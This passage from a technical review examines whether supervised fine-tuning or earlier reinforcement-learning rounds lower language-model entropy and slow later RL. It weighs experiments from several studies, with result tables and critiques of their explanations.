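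In one test by Garg and colleagues, a policy started with more than 99.9% of its probability on a worthless action. After 1,000 steps, the policy had learned nothing with either the usual estimate or the exact gradient, but it had found the rewarding action with the alternative. When they removed the noise from the rewards, none of the methods succeeded.

They then tried two standard control problems. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, and in Acrobot, a two-part pendulum has to swing upwards. Halfway through training, they swapped the effects of the left and right actions. On MountainCar, the two estimates had performed similarly before the swap, each with its best settings, but only the alternative recovered afterwards. The swap made rewards fall well below the baseline, and the entropy of the policy trained with the alternative jumped at that moment, while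 the other policy's did not. The difference between the estimates was smaller on Acrobot and on a third problem with a neural network. Adding an entropy bonus to the usual estimate did not seem to help, in contrast to Mei and colleagues' result with exact gradients.

When a program marks the answers in GRPO, the same answer always gets the same mark, so the reward has no noise. The baseline is the average reward of the current group, so it is never out of date. If all eight answers in the group are the same, the difference between reward and baseline is therefore exactly zero.

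### Does the slowdown survive in practice?

Most developers train language models with an optimiser such as Adam rather than by following the plain gradient. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. If the gradients were tiny but exact, this division would cancel the factor of q, and the reversal would take time proportional to the logit gap, much as with SFT. But when the wanted answer is rare, most groups produce a gradient of zero, which Adam cannot enlarge. Different prompts also share the same weights, so the prompts with larger gradients set the scale by which Adam divides the rest.

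Mei and Osband ran a test with both Adam and shared weights. They trained a small network for between 1 and 10,000 steps to give the same wrong digit for every image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Then they rewarded correct digits for 10,000 steps. With the ordinary policy gradient, the longer the network had trained on the wrong digit, the more errors it made at the end. With the delightful policy gradient, the final error rate hardly depended on how long the earlier training had lasted.

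This comparison bears on whether low entropy slows learning or only accompanies damage to the network. Both methods started from networks with the same history, so the earlier training cannot have destroyed the ability to learn, and the ordinary update rule must cause at least part of the slowness. It is less clear why the remedy worked so well. All wrong digits earn zero, so on most images no answer earns less than the favourite, and the simple form of self-trapping cannot occur. The network was also tiny compared with language models and had only ten possible answers.

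GRPO has its own way of enlarging small signals. In its standard form, it divides the advantages in each group by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in eight is right, this raises its advantage from 0.875 to about 2.6, roughly a threefold increase. If a group were large enough to measure the average exactly, the effect would be greater still, and the time for the reversal would become

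2(1 − 2q)/√(q(1 − q)),

which is 5.3 at q = 0.1 and 63 at q = 0.001, compared with 13 and 1,013 before. But groups of eight are far too small for this at q = 0.001, since more than 99% of them have no variation to enlarge. GRPO's clipping also slows the later growth of a rare answer. If it holds each batch to a 20% increase, an answer at 0.001 needs about 34 successful batches to reach one half.

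Shared weights might also help, because a model's certainty varies with the context. Rewarding a behaviour on prompts where the model already shows it fairly often could make it more likely on prompts where it is rare. The size of this effect depends on how the network generalises, which cannot be predicted from a calculation with separate logits.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test on language models in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation in full. The table shows how often four unmodified models produced the quotation before and after RL.

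| Model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The order matches the theory's prediction, and the largest model failed completely because it never produced the quotation. These models differ in more than their starting probability, so a comparison within one model is more informative. After Clay and colleagues used SFT to raise Qwen3-1.7B's starting probability to 14%, RL raised it to 98.7%. The results also show that Aphale and Liu's threshold is not a sharp cutoff. At a starting probability of 3.5%, three-quarters of groups of eight would carry no signal, but Qwen2-7B still learned the quotation after about 40 steps without visible progress.

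Clay and colleagues then gave partial credit, which they call a dense reward. For the quotation, they scored each answer by how few edits would turn it into the target. Qwen3-1.7B had started at 0.48% and reached 10% with the all-or-nothing reward. With partial credit, it reached nearly 50%. They repeated the comparison on a problem from the 2025 AIME, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which initially solved it in 3.9% of attempts. The all-or-nothing reward raised the solve rate to 10.2%. The rate rose to 92.2% when another language model gave credit for each of five steps towards the solution.

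Partial credit makes a rare answer easier to reinforce by rewarding the more common steps toward it. If an answer must depart from the model's habits at three points, and each departure has a probability of 0.1, the whole answer has a probability of 0.001. An all-or-nothing reward can reinforce the departures only when all three occur together. A reward for each departure can reinforce the first departure in a tenth of all answers, and once that is common, the model can reach the second more easily.

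This exception to the argument has limits. Edit distance also rewards near misses, and the copy of Qwen3-1.7B that already produced the quotation 14% of the time ended up less accurate with partial credit than without it. More importantly, Clay and colleagues trained a version of the AIME model away from the correct answer until it gave that answer in none of 128 attempts. Teaching it the answer again resembles a correction that has to restore something earlier training removed. With partial credit, the model's average reward rose to about 0.6, so it relearned many of the intermediate steps, but it still never gave the correct final answer.

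They also gave random rewards to three successive versions of OLMo 3 (base, SFT and DPO). On a broad set of prompts, random rewards eventually raised the entropy of all three, but each stage of fine-tuning delayed the rise. This agrees with Garg and colleagues' finding that reward noise has little effect on a saturated policy, although the versions also differ in other ways. Resistance to rewards can be useful, because the SFT version's performance in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following collapsed as its entropy rose.

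A developer can use partial credit for some corrections but not others. A judge can recognise intermediate steps in a long solution, and code can pass some of its tests. But if the model has to say "no" where it now says "yes", there is no partly correct answer to reward.

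## Does too much supervised fine-tuning spoil later reinforcement learning?

Most developers run SFT before RL, and many start RL from the SFT checkpoint with the best test score. More SFT tends to raise that score but also lowers entropy. If a low-entropy model learns poorly from rewards, the highest-scoring checkpoint may be a bad place to start. Researchers can test this by training one model for different numbers of epochs (passes over the SFT data) and then giving every checkpoint the same RL.

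### From one epoch to six

Aphale and Liu ran this experiment on two programming models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. SFT used 5,000 programming problems with short reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. RL then ran for 400 steps, using GRPO with groups of eight, no KL penalty, and a reward only for programs that passed every test. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Every 50 steps, they tested the models on 40 short Python problems, sampling 20 answers to each.

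| Model | SFT epochs | Entropy before RL (nats) | pass@1 before RL | Highest pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen | 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen | 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| Qwen | 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen | 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 0.399 | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek | 1.9 | 0.274 | 38.3% | 89.1% |
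| DeepSeek | 3.8 | 0.285 | 41.3% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek | 5.8 | 0.185 | 41.3% | 88.8% |

A developer who chose the Qwen checkpoint with the highest pass@1 would have picked the one that did worst in RL. In one seed, the one-epoch model reached a pass@10 of 82.4% by step 250 and stayed close to that level. The 5.8-epoch model peaked at 52.7% in the first test, at step 50, then fell to 17.6% by step 200 and recovered to only 33.1% by the end. Before RL, the two models had solved nearly the same share of problems at least once in 64 attempts (93% and 90%), so the model could still produce right answers after the extra SFT.

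DeepSeek's entropy also fell by more than half, but there was no such reversal. All four checkpoints improved slightly during RL and finished close together.

A larger re-test of the Qwen models, with 128 answers per problem, found a much smaller difference. After RL, pass@10 was 59.7% for the one-epoch start and 55.3% for the 5.8-epoch start, a gap of 4.4 points compared with 32.5 in the earlier test. RL had lowered pass@10 for all five Qwen checkpoints, by 6.7 points for the one-epoch start and 14.8 points for the 5.8-epoch start. Sampling more answers makes the estimate more precise but should not shift its average. The choice of each run's peak does not explain the discrepancy either, because the one-epoch model stayed within 5% of its peak until the end of the run. The most heavily fine-tuned Qwen model did worst in both tests, but by very different margins.

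### Does missing signal explain the decline?

Aphale and Liu explain the Qwen result as a cycle with five stages:

1. Long SFT lowers the model's entropy.
2. The model gives nearly the same answer eight times in each group.
3. The rewards within each group stop varying.
4. GRPO has almost no gradient to follow.
5. The optimiser's leftover momentum and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, erode the model's abilities, and success becomes rarer still.

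By step 200, the 5.8-epoch Qwen model was right in only 2% of attempts. At that rate, 85% of groups of eight would provide no signal. Most groups are uninformative when the success rate is below 8.3%. DeepSeek began with success rates more than four times that threshold, so under this explanation it never entered the cycle.

The cycle could explain why the Qwen model failed to recover, but not why it got worse to begin with. Its success rate fell from 18.7% before RL to 8.5% at step 50. At those rates, the formula predicts that between 19% and 49% of groups carry no signal. Most groups therefore still carried some, and the early updates themselves probably caused the decline. The true share of uninformative groups is uncertain because these success rates come from the test problems. For RL, Aphale and Liu chose other problems, which an intermediate checkpoint had solved in 1 to 14 of 16 attempts.

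The second stage is doubtful too. If a model gave the same answer every time, ten attempts would succeed no more often than one. At step 200, the collapsed model's pass@1 was 2.0% and its pass@10 was 17.6%, almost the same as the 18% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts with a 2% chance each. The model's rare successes were spread over many problems, which is unlikely if its answers were nearly identical, unless tiny differences decided whether a program passed.

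The entropy measurements are inconclusive because they cover only the first token of each answer. A short warm-up had taught the models to start their answers with a reasoning marker, so the measurements may partly reflect how reliably a model starts in the right format. Across the 15 Qwen runs, entropy before RL had a rank correlation of +0.69 with peak pass@10 (+1 would mean identical rankings). But the 3.8-epoch checkpoint had higher average entropy than the 1.9-epoch and 2.9-epoch checkpoints and did worse than both. The reward variance that the formula predicts before RL had a correlation of −0.75 with peak pass@10, so checkpoints that should have started with more signal tended to end up with lower scores.

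Aphale and Liu propose screening out checkpoints with an entropy below 0.18 nats before RL. In the seed they used to set it, this cutoff excludes the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which did best in the larger re-test, and keeps the 3.8-epoch one. They say the exact cutoff is specific to this model and claim only that lower entropy signals higher risk.

### Two failed rescues

If low entropy caused the failure, raising it or keeping it from falling further should help. Aphale and Liu tried both, with one seed each.

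The first intervention, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 during RL, lowered the peak pass@10 of the one-epoch model from 82.4% to 68.4% and that of the 5.8-epoch model from 52.7% to 46.1%. No other weights were tested. If the penalty used the pre-RL model as its reference, as is usual, it would have kept the overtrained model close to the distribution it needed to move away from.

The second attempt changed the SFT itself by adding label smoothing. Instead of putting all the probability on the correct token, the training target spreads 10% of it evenly over the whole vocabulary. The 5.8-epoch model trained this way had the highest entropy of any checkpoint. Its pass@1 before RL was 60.0%, more than three times that of any other Qwen checkpoint, but its pass@10 never rose above 21.4% during RL.

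Aphale and Liu conclude that entropy is necessary but not sufficient. They argue that smoothing puts the extra probability on arbitrary tokens instead of plausible alternatives. This is a reasonable objection to smoothing in general, but it would lead us to expect a lower success rate before RL, and the rate was much higher. Missing signal cannot explain the failure either, since only about 2% of groups would be uninformative at a success rate of 60%. If the two measurements are comparable, the model must have lost nearly two-thirds of its success rate by the first test at step 50, because pass@10 cannot be lower than pass@1. An unstable training run would explain this drop better than a model that could not learn.

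The failed rescues therefore say little about whether entropy is the cause. Aphale and Liu acknowledge that a successful rescue would be stronger evidence.

### Thirty-two epochs and large gradients

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, tested much heavier overtraining. They trained EvoLM-4B, a small research model, on mathematics for either 2 or 32 epochs, then gave both versions the same RL. They chose this model because its developers had kept test questions out of its pretraining data, which makes gains from RL easier to trust.

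| | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT loss at the end | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| Average score before RL | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Average score after RL | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Gain from RL (points) | 7.9 | 4.9 |

The averages cover five mathematics benchmarks and three on other subjects. The 32-epoch model started slightly ahead and finished behind, so its smaller gain does not simply reflect a higher starting point. It gained less on both mathematics and the other subjects. It still improved by almost half of its initial score, so overtraining slowed its learning without stopping it.

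Liu and colleagues found that the 32-epoch model had much larger gradients than the two-epoch model throughout RL, yet its weights changed less and its reward rose less. This is evidence against the explanation that it learned less because rewards gave it almost no gradient.

This is possible because the vanishing-gradient calculation concerns logits, while training adjusts weights. The gradient on a weight is the gradient on each logit multiplied by how strongly that logit depends on the weight, summed over all logits. Small gradients on the logits can therefore produce large gradients on the weights if the logits are very sensitive to the weights. Liu and colleagues found that the 32-epoch model had larger weights, a few of which were extremely far from their values in the base model. They conclude that the model had reached a sharp region, where a small change to the weights changes the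 outputs a lot.

Large gradients also do not necessarily move the weights far, because Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which removes most of the effect of a large gradient. If the gradients also point in different directions from step to step, the updates largely cancel out. The overtrained model may therefore have received plenty of training signal that did not add up to a consistent change.

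In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop, with mixed results. After RL, the moderately trained version completed 78.3% of the shop tasks and the overtrained one 70.3%. But the overtrained version did better on airline tasks from the same benchmark, completing 19.9% compared with 16.1%.

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) found the same pattern with much less SFT. A 7-billion-parameter model that reads screenshots learned to navigate a simulated app by clicking icons. RL started from checkpoints with one to five epochs of SFT. The one-epoch model began with the lowest reward, but it learned fastest and settled at the highest reward. Answers earned separate credit for the type of action, the position of the click, the choice of icon and the format, so a group of answers could differ in reward even when none was fully correct. This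 makes a complete loss of signal a less likely explanation for the pattern.

### When success is very rare

The harm from SFT should be greatest on problems that a model hardly ever solves, because only its unusual attempts can earn a reward. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) studied such problems in *POPE* with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned. They collected 256 mathematics problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, and compared several ways of using human-written solutions.

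| Training on the hard problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| RL only | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| SFT on full human solutions, then RL | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the opening of a human solution plus the model's own successful ending, then RL | 5.1% | 24.5% |
| RL with the opening of a human solution in half of the prompts | 15.5% | 42.5% |

Both kinds of SFT left the model worse off than RL alone. The last two rows are the most useful comparison because they use the same human-written openings. These helped when the model read them in the prompt but hurt when it trained on them, so the information itself was not the problem. Qu and colleagues also report that entropy collapsed after SFT on the openings and stayed low throughout RL. Sampling then kept producing near-duplicates of the same few approaches.

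However, SFT had changed how the model reasoned as well as its entropy. Human solutions are short and polished, whereas the model normally works at length and checks itself. When Qu and colleagues stopped SFT early to avoid memorisation, the model had high entropy but could not reliably write in either its own style or the human one, and it was again a poor starting point for RL. Adding an entropy bonus during RL on the original model made its entropy grow out of control, and it solved no more of the hard problems than with ordinary RL.

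### Predicting the result of RL

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) looked for a better guide to a model's performance after RL than its score after SFT. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, varying the SFT data and the number of epochs. They then ran GRPO on mathematics problems and measured the average score on seven benchmarks.

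With the same amount of computation, two epochs of SFT on half the examples usually gave better results than one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL. Mistral-NeMo-12B's score after SFT kept rising for up to four epochs, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. For Qwen3-4B, SFT substantially raised the score before RL but lowered the score after RL.

Kang and colleagues also trained a model on only the shortest solutions. It improved quickly during SFT but scored significantly lower after RL than a model trained on a random selection. The short solutions were closer to what the model already wrote, so it could imitate them without learning much that RL could build on.

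In one set of runs with Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Pass@64 and the loss on reasoning examples held out of the SFT data were better predictors. When the models differed in the number of examples and epochs, these two measures predicted their ranking after RL almost correctly, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the score after SFT. When the models differed in their choice of data, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.98 for pass@64 and about 0.7 for the score after SFT.

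Both measurements fit the theory of rare answers, though neither measures entropy. Pass@64 shows whether a model can still find a correct answer for RL to reinforce. The held-out loss mainly penalizes misplaced certainty. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the loss, while one at 0.001 adds 6.9. Two equally certain models can therefore have the same entropy but very different losses if one is right and the other is wrong.

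However, pass@64 is an incomplete guide to how well a checkpoint will do in RL. In Aphale and Liu's experiment, it varied by only 3.5 points among Qwen checkpoints that did very differently during RL. Pass@64 counts a problem as solved if even one of 64 attempts is correct, but an RL group of eight attempts will usually miss an answer that rare.

### Low entropy without lasting harm

*Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (Shen, 2026) found that large differences in entropy barely changed the result. The study trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on geometry problems. Two versions began with SFT on correct solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher. A third used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. The teacher usually gives some probability to several tokens, so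 this method can preserve alternatives that a single written solution leaves out.

The distilled model's entropy was 0.10 to 0.16 nats early in RL, compared with 0.015 to 0.04 for the SFT models, and it remained higher late in training. Yet the best scores during RL were 53.6% for the distilled model and 53.8% and 53.1% for the two SFT models. Before RL, the distilled model had led on pass@16 by 2.0 and 5.2 points. After RL, all three models were within 1.1 points of one another and nearly equal on a second benchmark.

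Shen cautions that the study covers one training task and has no repeated runs with different seeds. The distilled model trained on all 2,101 problems, while the SFT models saw only the 807 that the teacher had solved. The task may also have left little room for a difference to show, because other published methods with the same model score between 53% and 55%. Such a ceiling would hide a difference in final scores, but it would not hide a complete failure to learn, which neither low-entropy model showed.

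Other work suggests that more SFT can help. Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to analyse data files by writing code. More epochs of SFT reduced the gain from RL, as in the studies above, but the checkpoints that performed better before RL still performed better after it. *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (2026) also cites evidence that stronger SFT models consistently perform better after large-scale RL.

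When Qiao and colleagues instead trained on the SFT and RL objectives at the same time and kept a high weight on the SFT objective throughout, entropy collapsed and the reward declined after a brief rise. The problem disappeared when they started with a high SFT weight and gradually reduced it.

### Why the results differ

Differences in how often the models succeeded before RL explain much of the disagreement. The table orders the experiments by how often the models were right on a single attempt.

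| Experiment | Success before RL | Result of more SFT or lower entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, hard problems | 0.6% (before SFT) | Much worse than RL alone |
| Liu and colleagues, EvoLM-4B | 9–10% | Smaller gain, lower final score |
| Aphale and Liu, Qwen | 15–19% | Lower pass@10 |
| Aphale and Liu, DeepSeek | 35–41% | No clear harm |
| Shen, SFT models | About 44% | No clear harm |

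When a model is already right fairly often, most groups contain both good and bad answers, even if its entropy is low. In Shen's study, the SFT models' pass@16 was at least 24 points higher than their pass@1, so on about a quarter or more of the test problems they must have been right sometimes and wrong at other times. GRPO needs this variation. DeepSeek's most heavily fine-tuned checkpoint had lower entropy than Qwen's least fine-tuned one (0.185 and 0.227 nats), but it was right more than twice as often, and heavy fine-tuning did not harm it. These experiments also differ in their models, tasks and measures of entropy, so the table suggests a pattern but doesn't prove it.

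Whether SFT is still improving the model also matters. In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, SFT on the full dataset raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 11% to 63%, a gain large enough to outweigh some loss of variety. In Aphale and Liu's experiment, increasing SFT from one epoch to 5.8 raised Qwen's success rate by less than four points and halved its entropy. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 30 extra epochs added less than one point.

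The studies probably also differ in how severely the models were overtrained, but entropy is a poor measure of this. Shen's SFT models had about the same entropy during RL as Liu and colleagues' 32-epoch model had before RL, but Shen had stopped SFT after 100 steps. A version trained for 200 steps scored 11.6 points lower on the second benchmark, and Shen left it out of the RL comparison. The null result therefore applies to models that had low entropy but were not overtrained. If long training does harm by distorting the weights, as Liu and colleagues' gradients suggest, these models could have escaped most of the harm despite their low entropy.

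In all of these experiments, RL rewarded the same kind of task that SFT had taught, so the model's habits were at least partly useful. A developer who wants to reverse a habit would reward answers that the SFT data had taught the model to avoid, so the initial success rate could be close to zero. The hard mathematics problems came closest to such a low rate, but RL still rewarded the model for doing the same task better rather than for behaving differently.

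## Does one round of reinforcement learning make the next one harder?

Developers often put a model through several rounds of RL, each on a different kind of task. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts with RLHF, then trains on instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. If each round leaves the model more certain of its answers, later rounds should achieve less than they would have without the earlier ones.

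Later rounds can still improve a model. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a round on science questions, tool use and structured output followed a round on instruction following. The later round raised several benchmark scores in about 70 steps, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. But we can't tell from this how large the gain would have been without the earlier round. A better test is to give the same second round to models with different first rounds.

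### Mathematics or physics first, then search

Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, ran such a test on 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. They trained a model with RL on either mathematics or physics, then gave it 400 steps of fresh RL on HoVer-hard. In this task, the model reads a factual claim and a summary of some search results, then writes one more search query to find the other Wikipedia articles needed to check the claim. Before any of this training, Qwen3-8B succeeds only 2.6% of the time.

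In a second round of training, on HoVer-hard, the model first trained with RL on mathematics fell to about zero accuracy within 40 steps and stayed there. The model first trained with RL on physics reached 19.9%. Tiwari and colleagues then repeated the first round with their own method, fast-slow training, and kept the second round the same. The mathematics model now learned HoVer-hard about as well as a model with no first round, and the physics model reached 24.2% and was still improving.

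Fast-slow training divides the learning between the weights, which change slowly, and the prompt, which can change quickly. Every six RL steps, a program called GEPA tests the current prompts on a sample of problems. Another language model, GPT-5.2, reads the failed attempts and proposes edits to the prompts, and GEPA keeps four or eight prompts that do best on different problems. RL then divides the attempts at each problem among these prompts and updates the weights.

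The prompts contain advice that training would otherwise have to build into the weights, such as using exact Wikipedia article titles in a query. On HoVer-hard, the trained weights scored 11.6% with the original prompt, and the untrained weights scored 10.6% with an improved prompt. The trained weights and improved prompt together scored 21.2%. For the same reward, the KL divergence from the starting model was up to 70% lower than with ordinary RL.

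### Why did the mathematics model fail?

Tiwari and colleagues argue that fast-slow training keeps a model able to learn because its weights move less. This explanation fits poorly with the results on mathematics, where the difference between the methods was largest. On that task, both methods moved the model about equally far for the same reward, and nearly all the improvement came from the weights. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the starting model. Qwen3-8B had little room to improve on mathematics, so they started that run from their own fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B-Base, which followed instructions less well.

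Both mathematics runs started from this version, so it can't by itself explain why only one of them failed later, but it may have made the failure more likely. HoVer-hard requires a search query inside a code block, whereas the mathematics task requires a final answer inside a box. A model that had learned to box every answer would fail HoVer-hard every time, and RL would have no success to reinforce. If this happened, near-certainty did block the second round, but a few supervised examples of the new format might have fixed the problem.

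A lack of successes cannot explain the whole result, however. Accuracy fell to zero during the second round, and groups without a single success barely change the model, so some of the early updates must have made it worse, as happened with Aphale and Liu's overtrained Qwen model. Even a small drop in accuracy on HoVer-hard could also leave the model with too few successes to learn from, because at a success rate of 2.6%, only about a fifth of groups of eight contain both a success and a failure.

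The physics result may not show any harm from RL. In a separate experiment, ordinary RL on HoVer-hard with no earlier round peaked at 19.7%, almost the same as the 19.9% after ordinary RL on physics. The runs may have differed in length, but the similar peaks suggest that fast-slow training on physics helped the model learn the new task, and that ordinary RL on physics didn't hurt it.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of entropy, because the first rounds also differed in their prompts and in how much of the task was encoded in the weights. Training under several changing prompts might itself have kept the model responsive to new instructions.

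### Switching tasks every 200 steps

Tiwari and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks in one continuous run, switching every 200 steps. The run started with HoVer, another version of the search task, then moved to CodeIO, in which the model predicts the output of a Python function, and then to physics. During the CodeIO stage, ordinary RL gained 2.6 points, rising from 18.5% accuracy to a peak of 21.1%. Fast-slow training gained 21.3 points and finished the stage at 39.8%.

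Ordinary RL did not bring Qwen3-8B's CodeIO score back to the 22.8% it had before any training. A fresh model did learn the task with ordinary RL, reaching almost 40%, but that took 500 steps, more than twice the length of the stage.

The appendix adds three other methods to the comparison. The table shows accuracy on CodeIO at the end of the whole run.

| Method | CodeIO accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 20.4% |
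| RL with 20% of each batch from earlier tasks | 19.1% |
| RL with a KL penalty towards the starting model | 20.2% |
| RL with a new prompt, optimised once at each switch | 34.2% |
| Fast-slow training | 40.6% |

All five methods kept accuracy on HoVer between 44% and 46%, so forgetting does not explain the differences. Neither practising old problems nor the KL penalty helped. But the penalty had a weight of only 0.001, which does little to restrain a policy, so this is a weak test of whether staying close to the starting model helps.

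One new prompt per task recovered most of the lost performance. Part of the recovery came directly from the prompt, since in a separate test an optimised prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy on CodeIO from 22.8% to 30.2%. A better prompt also makes successes more common, which gives RL more to reinforce. On a path-finding puzzle that the model almost never solved at first, ordinary RL made no visible progress for about 250 steps, while fast-slow training began to succeed after about 50. These results suggest that the model's weights could still change, but that ordinary RL gave them too little useful signal.

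Results with other tasks and orders are also evidence against a general loss of plasticity. When training went from physics to CodeIO to HoVer, ordinary RL again did badly on CodeIO, finishing at 23.8% compared with 37.1% for fast-slow training. But it reached 49.0% on HoVer, the third task, which was 3.4 points higher than fast-slow training. The difficulty seems specific to CodeIO rather than growing with each round. In a run with six short reasoning tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model learned every task with ordinary RL, although fast-slow training finished each stage 4.5 points higher on average.

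Another complication in the continuous runs is that Tiwari and colleagues did not reset the optimiser when the task changed. With their settings, about 45% of the weight in Adam's running average of squared gradients still comes from the first task at the end of the second 200-step stage. If the first task had larger gradients, Adam would have made smaller updates on the second. Fast-slow training also kept its optimiser state and still learned, but part of the slowdown in ordinary RL could come from the optimiser rather than the model.

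### A near-certain model that learned faster

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) describes a model that became almost certain of one answer and then learned a new task faster. The study's design comes from experiments on learned helplessness in dogs. In each pair of dogs, one could end an electric shock by pressing a panel. Its "yoked" partner received the same shocks, but its panel did nothing.

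Schulz made pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B and had them play a game in which they chose A or B twice. One copy had control over its rewards, earning one 90% of the time when it answered B and then A, and 10% of the time otherwise. The other, yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies received a small penalty for choosing B first. After 64 updates, each based on eight games, both copies had to learn a similar game with a different name and with X and Y in place of A and B.

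The copies with control gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 games, or 98.6%. Their answers, pooled over all these games, had an entropy below 0.09 nats. The yoked copies gave that sequence only 15% of the time, and most often answered A twice, which avoided the cost. Yet the copies with control learned the new game faster in all eight pairs, gaining an average of 4.0 points more in expected reward after costs. Both kinds of copy came close to the maximum after 16 updates.

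The effect also appeared with eight other starting checkpoints (3.0 points) and with the larger Qwen3-1.7B (3.9 points). Copies that had no reward training learned about as fast as the yoked copies, so the effect arose mostly because control helped the copies that had it, rather than because its absence harmed the yoked copies. Much of the benefit came from practising consistent answers. Schulz trained other copies to imitate the answers of the copies with control, without rewards, and they gained 3.4 points more than copies with no reward training, compared with 3.8 points more for the copies with control.

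This comparison doesn't cleanly separate high from low entropy, because Schulz used supervised training before the game to teach every copy to answer B and then A. The copies with no reward training may therefore have been nearly as certain as those with control. The result still shows that near-certainty on one task doesn't have to slow learning on the next.

A second experiment removed the difference in practice by training both copies in each of 16 pairs on the same answers, which Schulz had written in advance, and giving both the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards always followed the sequence B, A, while the other's followed random answers. The copies then learned the new task through supervised training. It used a different format and required three answers in a row from three options. The copies with consistent rewards gained 8.7 points more in the probability of the correct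 sequence, and did better in every pair. They also started 2.9 points ahead. The measured gain excludes this lead, but the lead could have affected how quickly the probability rose.

### Evaluation scores and learning speed

In the first experiment, the copies had to learn four target sequences, each in a separate run. On the two sequences that repeated the same answer, the copies with control started 2.4 and 0.9 percentage points of probability behind their yoked twins, but after four updates they were 9.7 and 12.2 points ahead. On these sequences, choosing the copies that scored higher before retraining would have meant choosing the slower learners.

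Schulz predicted the difference by simulating each copy with its Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes to the weights change the outputs. The simulation predicted advantages of 3.1 to 5.4 points across the four targets, close to the observed 3.3 to 5.4. When Schulz gave both copies the same Jacobian but kept each copy's starting answers, the predicted advantage almost disappeared.

Entropy is a property of the current answers, so it would not reflect this difference either. Schulz suggests estimating the speed of learning directly, with a short trial run or a forecast from the weights.

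### Why the two studies differ

Schulz's first round was much shorter than a stage of Tiwari and colleagues' continuous run. Each of Schulz's copies played 512 games, whereas a 200-step stage in that run used about 51,000 answers. Damage that builds up slowly would not have had time to appear in Schulz's first round. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that long pretraining alone can reduce plasticity. Schulz also used a much smaller model and trained only 38 million of its weights, in four of its 28 layers.

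The new game also had only four possible sequences, and Schulz calculated the training gradient exactly from their probabilities instead of sampling answers, so training didn't depend on finding a rare answer. In HoVer-hard, the model has to find a good query by sampling from countless possible ones.

Another difference is whether the new task shares the contexts in which the model had become certain. Schulz's copies were certain about A and B in one named game, then had to choose between X and Y in another, so they could learn the new game without giving up the old answer. If Tiwari and colleagues' mathematics model had a fixed answer format that carried over to the search task, it would have had to unlearn that format before it could succeed. The theory of rare answers predicts slow learning only in the second case.

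In Schulz's study, the target most like a correction was the reversed rule, which rewarded the opposite sequence to the one the model had learned. In the eight pairs from the original checkpoint, the copies with control had an advantage of at least 3.3 points on every target, including this one. But across the eight other checkpoints, their advantage on the reversed rule was only 0.6 points (95% interval −0.5 to 1.8), which is compatible with a small benefit, no effect or slight harm. All the copies had kept practising the reversed sequence in another game, so they already gave it often when the test began. Neither study tests the hardest case, in which a model must reverse an answer in the same context where it is almost certain of it.

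### Does mathematics leave too little entropy for later tasks?

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, offer more direct evidence about entropy. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and general chat in both orders, with two passes over the data for each. Training on chat alone gave an average chat score of 47.9. With mathematics first, the same chat training gave 38.3, 9.6 points lower. With chat first, the mathematics score was 60.4, less than a point below the 61.3 from mathematics alone.

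Cai and colleagues call this "rigidity" and link it to entropy, which usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training. The model trained on mathematics first had lower entropy on the chat data than the model trained only on chat. This matches the weak form of the hypothesis.

Their other results make it less clear that entropy itself is the cause. When they doubled the amount of mathematics training, the later chat score was 39.3, slightly better than with the original amount. If mathematics training harms later learning by lowering entropy, we might expect more of it to do more harm. But Cui and colleagues found that most of the fall in entropy comes early in RL, so the extra training may have lowered entropy only a little further.

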